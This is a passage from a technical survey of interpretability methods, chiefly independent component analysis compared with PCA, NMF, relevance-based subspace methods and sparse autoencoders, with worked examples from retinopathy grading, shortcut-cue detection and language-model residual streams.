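To group components, an analyst needs a measure of how dependent they are. Oyama and colleagues tried the simplest one, the average of y₁²y₂², where y₁ and y₂ are the scores of two components. They applied it to 300-number vectors that represent English words. After ICA, the average was 1.93 for a component for cooked dishes and another for beer. It was 0.99 for the dishes component and one whose top words include "statesman" and "astronomer", close to the 1 expected for independent scores.

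They also asked a language model, GPT-4o mini, which of two components was closer in meaning to a third. It chose the most dependent partner in 69 per cent of cases and a weakly dependent one in 27 per cent. When the comparison used the fifth most dependent partner instead, the model chose that partner in 56.5 per cent of cases. The dependence remaining between components was therefore an informative but far from perfect guide to how close they were in meaning.

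The same measure can show where a dependence comes from. The average is a sum over words, so one can list the words that add most to it. For the components led by "dna" and "acid", these words include "ribose" and "deoxyribose", which belong to both topics. With a classifier, one could list the photographs with the largest values of y₁²y₂² and check whether they show two lesions together, a single lesion split in two, or signs of a faulty camera.

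Grouping should depend on how far the average is from 1, whether above or below. In the example with two lesions, severity and predominance are never both nonzero, so the average is 0. A rule that merged only components with averages well above 1 would leave these two separate, and the explanation would still split them misleadingly.

The components for words were easy to interpret despite their dependence, which may seem to contradict the example with lesions. The difference lies in the kind of dependence. Suppose that two causes tend to be large at the same time but have random signs, so that they are uncorrelated. If both have unit variance and an average fourth power of m, and the average of s₁²s₂² is q, the excess kurtosis of a score at an angle θ from the first cause is

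m − 3 + (6q − 2m) cos²θ sin²θ.

If m is greater than 3q, turning the direction away from either cause makes the score more Gaussian, and ICA can still find both. With q = 2, each cause needs an excess kurtosis above 3, and a cause that is rarely active can easily have that. But lesion counts cannot be negative, so when severe disease increases two of them together, they become correlated, and whitening prevents ICA from returning both.

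## Whether the network uses the component

The network may not use a component even if it matches a cause exactly. ICA depends only on how the features vary between images, not on how the network uses them. In the two-cause example, the features are f₁ = 2s₁ + s₂ and f₂ = s₁ + 2s₂. If a class has the score 2f₁ − f₂ = 3s₁, the second cause does not affect the score, because its effects on the two features cancel. Yet the second cause accounts for half of the features' total variance, and ICA recovers it as clearly as the first.

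At the last hidden layer, an analyst can spot a component the network doesn't use because its weight βₖ is zero. But if the analyst keeps only a few components, they may be unused, and the evidence that decided the score may be left in the remainder. At an earlier layer, there is no fixed weight to check, because a component's effect on the score depends on what else is in the image.

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network in which the variance due to a property was a poor guide to whether the network used it. The network was trained to output two yes-or-no properties of its input, one easy to compute and one hard, and it got both right on new data. Its last layer computed both outputs from the same hidden features, but the easy property accounted for over 50 per cent of the features' variance and the hard one for only about 5 per cent. The leading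 PCA directions grouped the inputs by the easy property alone. Whitening gives every direction the same variance, so ICA could still find the hard property, unless the analyst had already dropped its direction for varying too little.

### Adding the model's response

Chormai and colleagues choose directions by their relevance to the class score. An attribution method first gives each neuron j a share Rⱼ of the score. The context vector, written g here, then holds

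gⱼ = Rⱼ / fⱼ

for every active neuron and zero for the others. It records how many points of class score each unit of a feature is worth on this image. If the attribution method multiplies each feature by the slope of the score, the context vector is simply the list of slopes. At the last hidden layer these are the class weights. At earlier layers they differ from image to image.

The relevance of a direction u of length one is

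R = (u·f)(u·g).

The first factor measures how much of the direction is present in the image, and the second measures how strongly the score depends on it. If either factor is zero, the relevance is zero. The relevance of a subspace is the sum of the relevances of a set of perpendicular directions that span it.

Principal relevant component analysis (PRCA) finds the direction with the highest average relevance over the images of one class. PCA without centring uses the eigenvectors of E[ffᵀ], and PRCA uses those of

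Σ = E[fgᵀ + gfᵀ].

The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the most relevant direction, and its average relevance is half the eigenvalue.

Suppose that a class has two equally common kinds of image, with features (4, 9) and (4, −3), and that its score is the first feature, f₁. The second feature varies a lot but doesn't affect the score. The context vector is (1, 0) and Σ is [[8, 3], [3, 0]], with eigenvalues 9 and −1. The relevance of each PRCA direction is half its eigenvalue, so the first direction, (0.95, 0.32), has a relevance of 4.5 and the second has −0.5. These add up to the class score of 4. The first PCA direction, (0.34, 0.94), lies mostly along the second feature and has a relevance of only 1.4.

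A single direction can thus contribute more than the whole score, because the other directions together count against the class. Chormai and colleagues found this in VGG16, where the average relevance was 11.47 for the full feature space, 13.63 for the first PRCA direction and 1.81 for the first PCA direction. In NFNet-F0, a more recent classifier, the first PCA direction, along which the features were largest, had a relevance of −2.22, meaning that it counted against the correct class.

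PRCA is of little use at the last hidden layer. If the context vector is the same for every image, Σ depends only on the average feature vector and the class weights, and it has at most one positive eigenvalue. PRCA then returns only one direction in favour of the class, so it cannot separate several reasons.

### Several relevant subspaces

Disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA) divides the feature space into K perpendicular subspaces. For data point n and subspace k, it keeps only the positive part of the relevance, R⁺ₖₙ, and pools these values in two steps:

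1. For each subspace, Pₖ is the square root of the average of (R⁺ₖₙ)² over all data points.
2. The objective is the square of the average of √Pₖ over all subspaces.

The first step favors subspaces that matter strongly on a few images. A relevance of 4 on one image in four gives Pₖ = 2, while a relevance of 1 on all four gives Pₖ = 1. The second step favors balance between subspaces. Two subspaces with P values of 2 and 2 give an objective of 2, while values of 4 and 0 give 1. The algorithm starts from random perpendicular directions and alternates between steps that raise the objective and steps that make the directions perpendicular again. Chormai and colleagues ran it from three starting points and kept the best result.

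They prove that DRSA becomes ICA, with kurtosis as the measure of non-Gaussianity, if four conditions hold:

- The context vector equals the feature vector.
- The features are centred and white.
- Each subspace is a single direction.
- The second pooling step averages the squares of the Pₖ instead of their square roots.

The relevance of a direction is then (u·f)², and the objective increases with the sum of E[(u·f)⁴] over all directions. Since every score has unit variance, maximising this sum maximises the total kurtosis.

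That is only one form of ICA. It looks for high kurtosis rather than kurtosis far from zero, so it would miss the causes in the two-cause example. The first condition is also unrealistic for a classifier, since the score would have to respond to each feature in proportion to that feature's own value. Unless the features are white, DRSA also can't recover causes like those in the example, because it requires directions at right angles and theirs are 37 degrees apart.

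The 2026 paper *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* decomposes hidden neurons' contributions to the output instead of their values. One could likewise run ICA on the products aₖfₖ. At the last hidden layer, this would give the same components as before if no weight aₖ is zero and the analyst keeps every direction, because ICA's result does not depend on the scale of the features. If the analyst keeps only the directions with the most variance, using the products would change which ones are kept.

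### Patch-flipping

To compare methods, Chormai and colleagues removed square patches from a photograph, starting with those that a heatmap marked as most relevant, and filled the gaps from the surrounding pixels. If the heatmap is right, the class score falls quickly. They summarised the result as the area under the score curve, where lower is better. For explanations with one direction, they used a heatmap of that direction's relevance alone. For explanations with four subspaces, they removed the top patches of all four heatmaps at each step.

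The table gives averages over 50 ImageNet classes, with layer-wise relevance propagation as the attribution method.

| Explanation | VGG16 | NFNet-F0 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary heatmap | 5.97 | 3.75 |
| One random direction | 9.28 | 5.46 |
| First PCA direction | 7.92 | 6.64 |
| First PRCA direction | 5.36 | 3.84 |
| Four random subspaces | 4.07 | 3.39 |
| Four subspaces, ignoring the model's response | 3.20 | 1.96 |
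| Four DRSA subspaces | 2.81 | 1.96 |

In VGG16, a single PRCA direction out of 512 gives a better heatmap than the full feature space. Chormai and colleagues attribute this to removing negative evidence that hides mildly relevant regions. In NFNet-F0, the first PCA direction does worse than a random one, which is consistent with the PCA direction's negative relevance.

With four subspaces, the benefit of using the model's response is less clear. Dividing the feature space at random already improves VGG16's score from 5.97 to 4.07, so 4.07 is the fair baseline. Choosing the subspaces without the response lowers the score by a further 0.87, and using the response lowers it by another 0.39, about twice the largest error bar. For NFNet-F0, using the response gives no further improvement.

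Chormai and colleagues did not test plain ICA. The most similar method they tested is the version that ignores the response, but it does not whiten the features, and its subspaces have many dimensions. The test also favours components that occupy separate regions of the image, which they intended because they expect different visual patterns to lie in different places. But in a retinal photograph, a colour cast from the camera also covers the lesions, so a method that correctly separated the two would produce overlapping heatmaps and could score badly.

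### Misleading cues

A network sometimes relies on a cue that happens to accompany a class in the training images. Researchers call this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that the effect is common in medical classifiers.

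Many of VGG16's training photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, and the network is known to use the watermark as evidence for "carton". Chormai and colleagues ran DRSA on this class with four subspaces and saw from the heatmaps that one subspace followed the watermark. The relevance of that subspace separated photographs that showed the effect from those that did not with an AUROC of 0.909, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. An earlier method, which groups whole heatmaps by similarity, reached 0.842.

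They then pasted watermarks onto a quarter of the photographs from four classes that the network often confuses with cartons. Accuracy fell from about 82 to 76 per cent. They recovered 3.6 percentage points by subtracting from the carton score any relevance of the watermark subspace above its usual level for cartons. Retraining the last layer recovered 4.8 points but required making watermarked images to train on.

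The watermark component is a faithful explanation because the watermark raised the score, even though a watermark does not make an object a carton. Similarly, a component that follows a camera's colour cast could be a cause of the grade a network gives an eye without having anything to do with the disease.

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, describe a network that identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60.0 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. Their method, which divides the variance of each layer among annotated properties of the participants, linked the network's output mainly to sex. When they retrained the network on a sample in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3 per cent, so most of the original network's advantage over guessing had come from signs of sex in the scans.

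### Removing one component

An analyst can test an ICA explanation by removing a component and measuring how the class score changes. The component should be removed by subtracting cₖdₖ from the features, where dₖ is the component's column in the mixing matrix. In the two-cause example, the image with causes (1, −1) has features (1, −1), so the class score 3f₁ − f₂ is 4. Removing the second cause changes the features to (2, 1) and raises the score to 5, because that cause contributed −1.

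Subtracting the features' projection onto the component's row in the unmixing matrix would instead leave the features at (0.4, 0.2) and the class score at 1. This subtraction would remove the second cause but also reduce the first from 1 to 0.2.

Removing a component correctly at the last hidden layer must change the score by exactly βₖcₖ, so this test only checks the analyst's code. Removing it at an earlier layer is informative because the remaining layers are nonlinear. Editing the photograph is informative whichever layer the component comes from. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) combines the two approaches by erasing concepts from the hidden features and then using an image generator to remove the same concepts from the photographs.

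Removing a component can also show how much a classifier's overall performance depends on it. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Look at What Matters*, built a retinopathy classifier whose severity score is a weighted sum of 14 numbers, each measuring how strongly a learned visual pattern appears in the photograph. They set these numbers to zero one after another. Kappa reached zero after seven removals when they started with the patterns that contributed most, and it fell much more slowly when they removed patterns in random order.

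The random order is a useful control, but the fall in kappa may exaggerate the loss of information. All the weights are positive, so setting a pattern's number to zero lowers the severity score, while the thresholds between grades stay the same. The classifier therefore gives eyes lower grades as more patterns are removed. If it gives every eye grade 0, kappa is zero even if the remaining patterns still rank the eyes well. Replacing each number with its average instead of zero would avoid most of this shift.

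### Objections to removal tests

Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, argue that removal tests are unreliable for two reasons. It is unclear how to delete one concept completely without affecting others, and the altered features may be unlike any that a real image produces, in which case a nonlinear network can respond unpredictably. The first problem affects ICA at every layer, since the analyst must decide whether removing a component means setting it to its average or making it absent. The second matters little at the last hidden layer, where the class score is a linear function of the features, but it is serious in earlier layers.

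Removing pixels raises similar problems. The network's performance may drop only because the altered images are unfamiliar, so a method called ROAR retrains the network on them, according to *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026). Later work found that the shape of the removed region can reveal the class.

Retraining a network without a component, however, does not test whether the original network used it. If microaneurysms and haemorrhages usually occur together, a network retrained without microaneurysms can grade eyes by haemorrhages, even if the original network relied entirely on microaneurysms. Retraining is better suited to checking whether an analyst has found an artefact. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) describes removing suspected watermark components from training images and retraining. For three types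 of watermark, accuracy peaked with 1.0 to 5.8 per cent of the components removed, or with 5.7 to 9.6 per cent of the pixels removed when an ordinary heatmap was the guide, though a share of components and a share of pixels are hard to compare.

Kumar and Ahuja prefer to calculate all the class scores from the explanation and compare them with the network's. To test this measure, they kept the correct directions but gave them random weights. The explanation still predicted the network's chosen class for 97.5 per cent of images, but the rank correlation between the two sets of class scores fell from 1.00 to 0.13. An analyst should therefore compare the scores of every class, not just the highest-scoring one. But a complete ICA explanation and any invertible mixture of its components both reproduce all the scores exactly, so this comparison cannot distinguish them, for the same reason that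 kappa could not test independence.

### Random rotations as a control

Testing ICA's choice of axes requires a measure that changes when the axes rotate. One such measure is the correlation between a component's contribution to the severe grades and the number of haemorrhages in the eye. The analyst could calculate this correlation for each ICA component and note the highest value, then do the same for the PCA components and for 999 random rotations of the whitened scores within the same subspace.

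If ICA's best component beats the best component of at least 950 rotations, its axes are probably better than arbitrary ones. Using the best component from each set of axes gives every set the same number of chances to produce a match. Comparing ICA with PCA shows whether searching for non-Gaussian directions improved on whitening alone.

### Matching maps to lesions

Researchers can now use public collections to count matches and misses. *One Scale, Four Texts* (2026) uses three of them, including IDRiD, which has 81 photographs with every pixel of each lesion type marked, and a subset of DDR with 757 photographs. Diseased eyes are overrepresented in these collections. For example, microaneurysms appear in 75.3 per cent of the DDR photographs, so the average component score there would be a poor reference point for patients at a screening clinic.

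How much a map overlaps the marked lesions also depends on the type of lesion. *Human Knowledge Integrated Multi-modal Learning for Single Source Domain Generalization* (2026) reports the most overlap for hard exudates, which are large and bright, and the least for microaneurysms. A component that follows exudates will therefore tend to score higher than an equally good one that follows microaneurysms, so comparing methods on one lesion type at a time is fairer.

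The annotations are uncertain. *Explainable Fundus Image Curation and Lesion Detection in Diabetic Retinopathy* (2025) reports an unweighted kappa between annotators on one photograph of 0.52 for exudates and 0.23 for another lesion type, even though their markings looked similar. Zhang and colleagues found that annotation style can affect which method appears better. Their maps located lesions well in DDR and IDRiD, but ordinary heatmaps did better for several lesion types in FGADR, where annotators had drawn much larger outlines. The median was 78 pixels per microaneurysm in FGADR, compared with 12 in DDR and 21 in IDRiD.

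A close match doesn't show that the network uses the component. A component's map could outline every haemorrhage in a photograph even if its weight for the predicted grade is zero. The analyst needs both the match and the component's contribution to that grade.

### Planting a known cause

The most controlled test is to add a cue to the training images. Rane and colleagues added an artificial microscope-lens effect to photographs of skin lesions and trained ten networks. The share of melanoma photographs with the effect ranged from 0 to 90 per cent across the networks, so they knew which networks could have learned it as a cue.

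When they gave photographs with the effect to the network trained without it, the early layers still registered the effect, but the later layers filtered it out. In a network trained with the effect in 40 per cent of melanoma photographs, it persisted to the output. ICA could therefore find a clear component for the effect in the early layers of both networks, although only the second uses it.

The experiment also shows that a common alternative, the linear probe, can mislead. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property of the image from a layer's features. For the network trained without the effect, the probe attributed up to 12 per cent of the total importance to the effect, and this share grew as the effect and melanoma became more correlated in the test photographs. The method of Rane and colleagues, which accounts for such correlations, kept the share below 1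 per cent in the last two layers.

For retinopathy, an analyst could add a small coloured mark to some of the grade 4 training photographs, train one network on the altered training set and another on the original, and run ICA on both networks. The mark should appear equally often in every grade of the test photographs, because ICA could not return the mark and severity as separate components if they were correlated. If the method works, removing the mark's component should lower the grade 4 score in the first network and leave it almost unchanged in the second.

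## ICA compared with other decompositions

Removing a component, comparing it with random rotations and planting a known cause can test any set of directions, not only ICA's. Researchers who explain image classifiers have mostly used clustering, PCA or non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), while those who study language models mostly use sparse autoencoders. These methods all rebuild the features as a weighted sum of directions, so the formula that splits a class score among ICA's components works for them too. But they choose different directions, so they can explain the same decision differently.

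### The same problem under different constraints

Fel and colleagues treat clustering, PCA, NMF and sparse autoencoders as versions of one problem. Let the rows of a matrix A be the feature vectors of many images. The task is to find component scores U and directions V that minimise

‖A − UVᵀ‖²,

the total squared error after rebuilding every feature vector from its scores. This alone leaves the axes open, because any invertible mixture of the components rebuilds the features equally well. Each method therefore adds a constraint. ICA fits the scheme less neatly, since it chooses its axes by the independence of the scores rather than by the error.

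| Method | What it optimises | Most components | What a component means for one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means clustering | Error, with exactly one component per image | One per image in the data | The image belongs to this group |
| PCA | Error, with perpendicular directions | One per feature | More or less than average along a direction of high variance |
| NMF | Error, with no negative scores or directions | No fixed limit, but usually far fewer than the features | This much of a part is present |
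| Sparse autoencoder | Error, with few nonzero scores per image | Usually many more than the features | This pattern is active, with this strength |
| ICA | Independence of the scores | One per feature | More or less than average of something that varies independently |

Suppose each of two lesion types appears in half of the images, independently of the other. The variables s₁ and s₂ are 1 if the corresponding lesion is present and 0 if it is absent, and the features are again f₁ = 2s₁ + s₂ and f₂ = s₁ + 2s₂. The features are (0, 0) for an image with neither lesion, (2, 1) with only the first, (1, 2) with only the second and (3, 3) with both. For an eye with both lesions, the class score 3f₁ − f₂ is 6, and the methods divide those 6 points as follows.

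| Method | Components | Contributions | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means, four clusters | One for each combination of lesions | +6 | 0 |
| PCA | Sum and difference | +3, 0 | 3 |
| ICA | The two lesions | +2.5, +0.5 | 3 |
| NMF, one solution | The two lesions | +5, +1 | 0 |
| NMF, another solution | The two features | +9, −3 | 0 |
| Sparse autoencoder, three components | Each lesion alone, and the pair | +6 | 0 |

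PCA and ICA use the average image, which has a score of 3, as their reference. If the reference were an image without lesions, ICA's contributions would be +5 and +1, the same as in the first NMF solution.

NMF has two rows because its solution is not unique. The directions (2, 1) and (1, 2) rebuild all four images exactly without negative numbers, and so do the original features, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The same is true of any two non-negative directions with all the data between them. In this example, the solution would be unique only if each lesion raised its own feature and left the other at zero.

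NMF, however, does not require independent causes. If the two lesions were both present or both absent in 80 per cent of images, the same four feature vectors would occur in different proportions, and the lesion directions would still reconstruct them exactly. ICA could not return both lesions in that case, because they would be correlated. DMA and IMA do not require independence either, but they need gradients and a faithful network. NMF needs only non-negative features, which most convolutional classifiers have.

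A sparse autoencoder favours few active components, which can lead it to add a component for a pair of lesions. With one component for each lesion, a quarter of the images have no active component, half have one and a quarter have two, so the average is one. Adding a third component for the pair lowers the average to 0.75. The explanation of an eye with both lesions then has a single entry, "both lesions, +6", although the lesions vary independently and contribute different amounts.

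Most concept-extraction methods for image classifiers fit their components to the images of one class at a time. Fel and colleagues point out that PCA can then miss a pattern that every image of the class contains, such as a dog's head in the class "dog", because the pattern adds little to the variance. ICA also subtracts the average from the data, so it can miss the same pattern, and the head's effect on the score would go into the constant. NMF does not subtract the average and can keep the head as a component.

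### Fidelity and readability

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, compared clustering, PCA and NMF at the last convolutional layer. Their method, ICE, splits the class score into one contribution per component and a remainder, as in the formula for ICA. They fitted 5 to 50 components for each of 1,000 ImageNet classes and 200 bird species, rebuilt the features, and checked how closely the resulting class scores matched the network's. PCA matched the network's scores best and clustering worst. NMF did nearly as well as PCA, though the gap widened with more components. Classifying images from the rebuilt features lowered accuracy by 2 to 5 per cent for PCA and NMF with 30 or more components.

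They then tested whether people could recognise the components. Each of 157 participants saw an image with one component's region highlighted and chose the matching component from five, each illustrated by example images. Random guessing would be correct 20 per cent of the time.

| Network and images | NMF | Clustering | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
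| ResNet50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF did significantly better than PCA in all three settings, but significantly better than clustering only with Inception-V3. PCA, the most faithful method, was the hardest to interpret. Participants did not always notice this difficulty. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, they reported about 78 per cent confidence with both PCA and NMF, although they were right half as often with PCA. An analyst should therefore not rely on a doctor's impression that a component makes sense.

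PCA may have done worse partly because of how the study displayed its components. The study showed the images with the highest scores on each component, but the sign of a PCA direction is arbitrary, so the recognisable pattern may be in the images with the lowest scores. The sign of an ICA component is also arbitrary, so a fair test would show the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring images for both methods.

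Fel and colleagues measured other properties of the three methods on ten ImageNet classes. The table gives their results for the last layer of ResNet50.

| Method | Relative error | Share of scores equal to zero | Instability | Distance from real features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| k-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.29 |

Instability is the average difference between the directions found in different subsets of the images. PCA is the least stable, although it gives a unique result for any one data set. If two directions have nearly the same variance, PCA may find blends of the two in a different sample. The last column measures how far the rebuilt feature vectors lie from the nearest real ones. PCA can rebuild features with negative values, which the network never produces.

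The study did not include ICA, but two of ICA's results can be inferred from PCA's. If ICA starts from the same PCA directions, it rebuilds the same feature vectors, so its error would again be 0.54 and its distance from real features 0.36. Only an experiment could measure how unstable it is. ICA's scores would rarely be exactly zero, so nearly every component would contribute to every decision. This matters little with three components but makes an explanation with hundreds hard to read. The human studies in *Overlooked Factors in Concept Based Explanations* (2023) found a practical limit of 32 concepts or fewer.

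Fel and colleagues also used NMF components to explain individual mistakes. When the network classified a photograph of an orange as a lemon, the component that contributed most was the texture of the peel, which the two fruits share. This component also contributed most in about 90 per cent of the lemon images. When another component, a pile of round yellow objects, contributed most, the network was right only 40 per cent of the time. ICA's contributions would allow the same analysis.

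Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, compared NMF directions with single neurons in a larger study, with 481 participants. Each trial showed nine images that strongly activated a neuron or direction and nine that did not, and the participant chose which of two new images belonged with the first nine. For ResNet50, participants were right 83.5 per cent of the time with NMF directions and 78.8 per cent with neurons.

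But participants could answer some trials without recognising the pattern, for example when all the strongly activating images showed monkeys and the others did not. When Colin and colleagues matched the two sets by type of object, the gap widened to 85.1 against 76.2 per cent. In VGG16 it was 81.5 against 77.1 per cent. NMF directions also became easier to recognise in deeper layers, while neurons showed no significant trend.

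Guessing gives 50 per cent, so the neurons were quite readable, which fits the more recent evidence that many neurons have one main function. The study also had no other decomposition as a control, so PCA or ICA directions might have shown an advantage over neurons too.

### The image study that included ICA

In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) tested ICA in layers near the input. They looked for tuning dimensions, a neuroscience term for properties of an image that account for much of the variation in a group of neurons. They collected feature vectors from random positions in a million ImageNet photographs and fitted several decompositions to them. For points along each component, they generated images that produced roughly the corresponding features in the network. They then judged by eye how the images changed from one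 end of the component to the other.

Their first test used an artificial layer of 28 Gabor filters, which respond to stripes and edges. The filters were known to differ in frequency, angle and phase (where the light and dark stripes fall). ICA found all three, with either three or six components. PCA found frequency and phase but not angle. NMF and locally linear embedding, a method for curved data, found none. Dey and colleagues suggest that PCA missed angle because its directions must be perpendicular.

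They then fitted 16 components to each of the first two layers of InceptionV1. From an earlier study of the individual neurons, they expected seven properties: the three properties of edges and four colour contrasts, such as green against purple. ICA found all seven in both layers. PCA missed the contrast between green and red in both layers, and edge frequency in the first.

PCA is a useful control because it used the same number of components and the same judges assessed it. But the judges knew which properties they hoped to find, and Dey and colleagues warn of confirmation bias. Angle also wraps around, since an edge turned by 180 degrees looks the same apart from its phase. "Found angle" must therefore mean that the angle changed visibly along part of a component.

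The result also comes from near the network's input, which makes it poorly suited to explaining a decision, because a component for edge frequency has no fixed weight for any class. More relevant evidence comes from near the output of Leemann and colleagues' bird classifier, where ICA's components matched the annotated attributes less well than PCA's. NMF shows the opposite pattern, failing on the Gabor filters but giving good results in the last layers. The best method may therefore depend on the layer, although the studies also differed in how they displayed and judged components.

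*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025), also by Dey and colleagues, compares principal components with neurons in AlexNet, an early image classifier. In the first fully connected layer, 42 principal components accounted for 80 per cent of the variance, while it took the 2,782 highest-variance neurons to account for the same share. PCA was bound to need fewer dimensions because it is designed to capture as much variance as possible with each one, but the size of the gap shows how redundant the layer is.

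In most layers, removing the leading principal components also reduced accuracy more than removing the leading neurons did. Each of those components holds more variance than a neuron, so removing the same number of components takes away more information. In a test of readability, 22 people saw two series of images for each component or neuron, one in order and one shuffled, and had to pick the ordered one. On average, they did better with principal components than with neurons in every layer.

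These results support combining neurons into directions, but only the readability test bears on PCA's particular axes rather than on the subspace they span.

### Repairing FastICA for language models

A sparse autoencoder consists of a trained encoder, which computes the component scores and sets most of them to zero, and a trained decoder, which rebuilds the features from the rest. This training can take a lot of computation. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) gives the example of Gemma Scope, a collection of hundreds of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. Each was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens, and the collection took over 20 per cent of the computation used to train GPT-3. Liu and Han asked how much of the same structure ICA could find without training another network.

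Standard FastICA did poorly on the residual streams of language models. With a million feature vectors per layer, it succeeded on only 2 of the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small. Some tokens produce extremely large feature vectors, which distort the whitening and the search. The usual stopping rule also requires every component to settle, so a few slow or oscillating components can cause a whole layer to be rejected.

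Liu and Han made three changes:

1. They scaled every feature vector to length one before centring. This raised the number of accepted layers from 2 to 8.
2. If the usual stopping rule failed, they accepted a layer when 95 per cent of its components had settled, and marked the others as unstable. This raised the number to 10, with 21.5 per cent fewer updates in total than the standard procedure.
3. If a layer still failed, they halved the number of components and tried again.

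The first change affects how one would explain a decision. Write |f| for the length of an image's feature vector. ICA now describes f/|f|, so at the last hidden layer the class score becomes

y = b + |f|(a·m + β₁c₁ + … + βₙcₙ),

where m is the average of the scaled vectors and the formula assumes that no component is missing. The contribution of component k is |f|βₖcₖ. The term |f|(a·m) now varies from image to image, so it is no longer a constant reference. It records how strongly the network responded overall, and an explanation has to list it as a separate entry.

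The second change makes ICA usable, but showing that its components are reproducible still requires comparing many runs, as Himberg and Hyvärinen did.

*Sparse autoencoders find highly interpretable features in language models* (Huben et al., 2024) used ICA as one of its baselines. According to Liu and Han, scikit-learn's standard FastICA was run without these repairs, so a poor result for ICA may reflect a poor fit. But Liu and Han evaluated their components with different tests, so they have not shown that repaired ICA would have won the original comparison.

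### What the components respond to

Liu and Han drew 50 settled components at random from each of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. Annotators studied the tokens with the strongest scores, proposed a label, and wrote sentences that should or should not activate the component. For example, one component in GPT-2 Small responds to the word "after". Replacing "after" with "when" in a sentence changed the component's score from −22.4 to −1.0.

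Of the 150 components, 127 received high-confidence labels, 8 medium-confidence and 7 low-confidence, and 8 remained unclear. A second expert tested the 127 high-confidence labels on new sentences and found 121 supported and 6 partly supported. The labels ranged from single words to video-game discussions and references back to one of two alternatives.

This is good evidence that ICA's components are readable, and the contrasting sentences make it stronger than a list of top examples would be. But the audit covered only one end of each component, left out the unsettled components, and included no matching sample of random directions or autoencoder components for comparison. It therefore cannot show how much of the readability is due to ICA.

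Liu and Han found that components with heavier tails also tended to be simpler, in that they needed fewer preceding tokens before they responded. The rank correlation between the number of tokens needed and excess kurtosis was between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models. A component that responds to one rare word has heavier tails and is easier to label than one that depends on a whole paragraph. This may partly explain why Huben and colleagues had found that features with higher kurtosis got better interpretability scores. A search for heavy-tailed distributions could therefore favour components that are easy to name over others that matter more to a decision.

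### Probing and perturbation

Liu and Han compared ICA with published sparse autoencoders on two tests from SAEBench, a collection of benchmarks. One of them, sparse probing, measures whether a few components are enough to recognise a topic. For each topic, the test picks the k components whose average scores differ most between texts on the topic and other texts, then trains a linear classifier on those alone. Liu and Han split each ICA component into positive and negative halves because autoencoder scores are never negative.

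ICA was competitive with the autoencoders and consistently better than PCA when results were averaged over eight data sets and two layers per model. The comparison with PCA is more useful here because both methods span the same space at full dimension, so ICA's advantage with few components must come from its axes. The retinopathy study's kappa could not provide this kind of evidence.

Targeted probe perturbation starts with a trained classifier for each topic. It then removes the components most associated with one topic and measures the effect on all the classifiers. If the components are good, removing them lowers the score for the target topic and leaves the other scores unchanged. ICA did better than the autoencoders when a small or medium number of components were removed. With larger numbers, the autoencoders caught up and sometimes did better. They have many more components than ICA,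 so removing the same number from each takes away a larger share of ICA's.

Liu and Han warn against relying on the perturbation test alone, citing Chanin (2026), *Are sparse autoencoder benchmarks reliable?*, which found that the test's results can depend heavily on the benchmark's settings. Another problem is that the test intervenes differently on the two methods, since removing an autoencoder component makes it absent, while setting a centred ICA score to zero makes it average. The test also measures the response of classifiers that the experimenters trained, not the language model's own output.

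### How far ICA and sparse autoencoders agree

For each ICA component, Liu and Han found the closest autoencoder direction, measured by the cosine of the angle between them, ignoring sign, where 1 means the same direction. Among the audited GPT-2 components, this cosine ranged from 0.10 to 0.75, with a median of 0.44. The results were similar for the other two models.

A large dictionary will contain a fairly close match for any direction by chance. In GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions, the best match for a random direction among 30,000 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.15. The median ICA component's best match has a cosine well above this level, and the lowest is below it. In the examples that Liu and Han list, the nearest autoencoder component was active on the ICA component's strongest token when the cosine was medium or high, and inactive when it was low.

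ICA and the autoencoder find some of the same structure, but each also finds components that the other does not. In a sentence about a bank, autoencoder components tended to peak at one word or a short phrase, while several ICA components stayed active across related words such as "deposit", "check" and "cash".

Liu and Han present ICA as a first look that takes little computation, rather than as a replacement for sparse autoencoders. Its main limit is that it can return no more components than the features have dimensions. When the third repair reduces the number further, the components no longer rebuild the features completely, which makes interventions less exact. Liu and Han also examined only what information each layer holds, not what the layer computes from it.

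### From general text to one classifier decision

The practical lessons are the easiest to apply to image classifiers. An analyst should check whether a few images have extremely large feature vectors, record which components converged, and examine the images that score highest and lowest on each component. Edited photographs can serve the same purpose as the contrasting sentences. If a component seems to respond to haemorrhages, its score should change when they are removed from a photograph and stay the same when something else is edited.

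The benchmark results carry over less well to a retinopathy classifier. Liu and Han fitted their components to a million tokens of general text, without choosing a task. A retinopathy classifier processes only retinal images, and its last hidden layer may hold little beyond the grade. A residual stream in the middle of a language model must support many possible continuations, so it probably keeps far more distinctions. ICA's success on a language model therefore does not show that a five-grade classifier has kept the causes a doctor cares about. The language-model study also does not calculate how much each component contributes to a particular output, which an analyst can do directly at a classifier's last layer.

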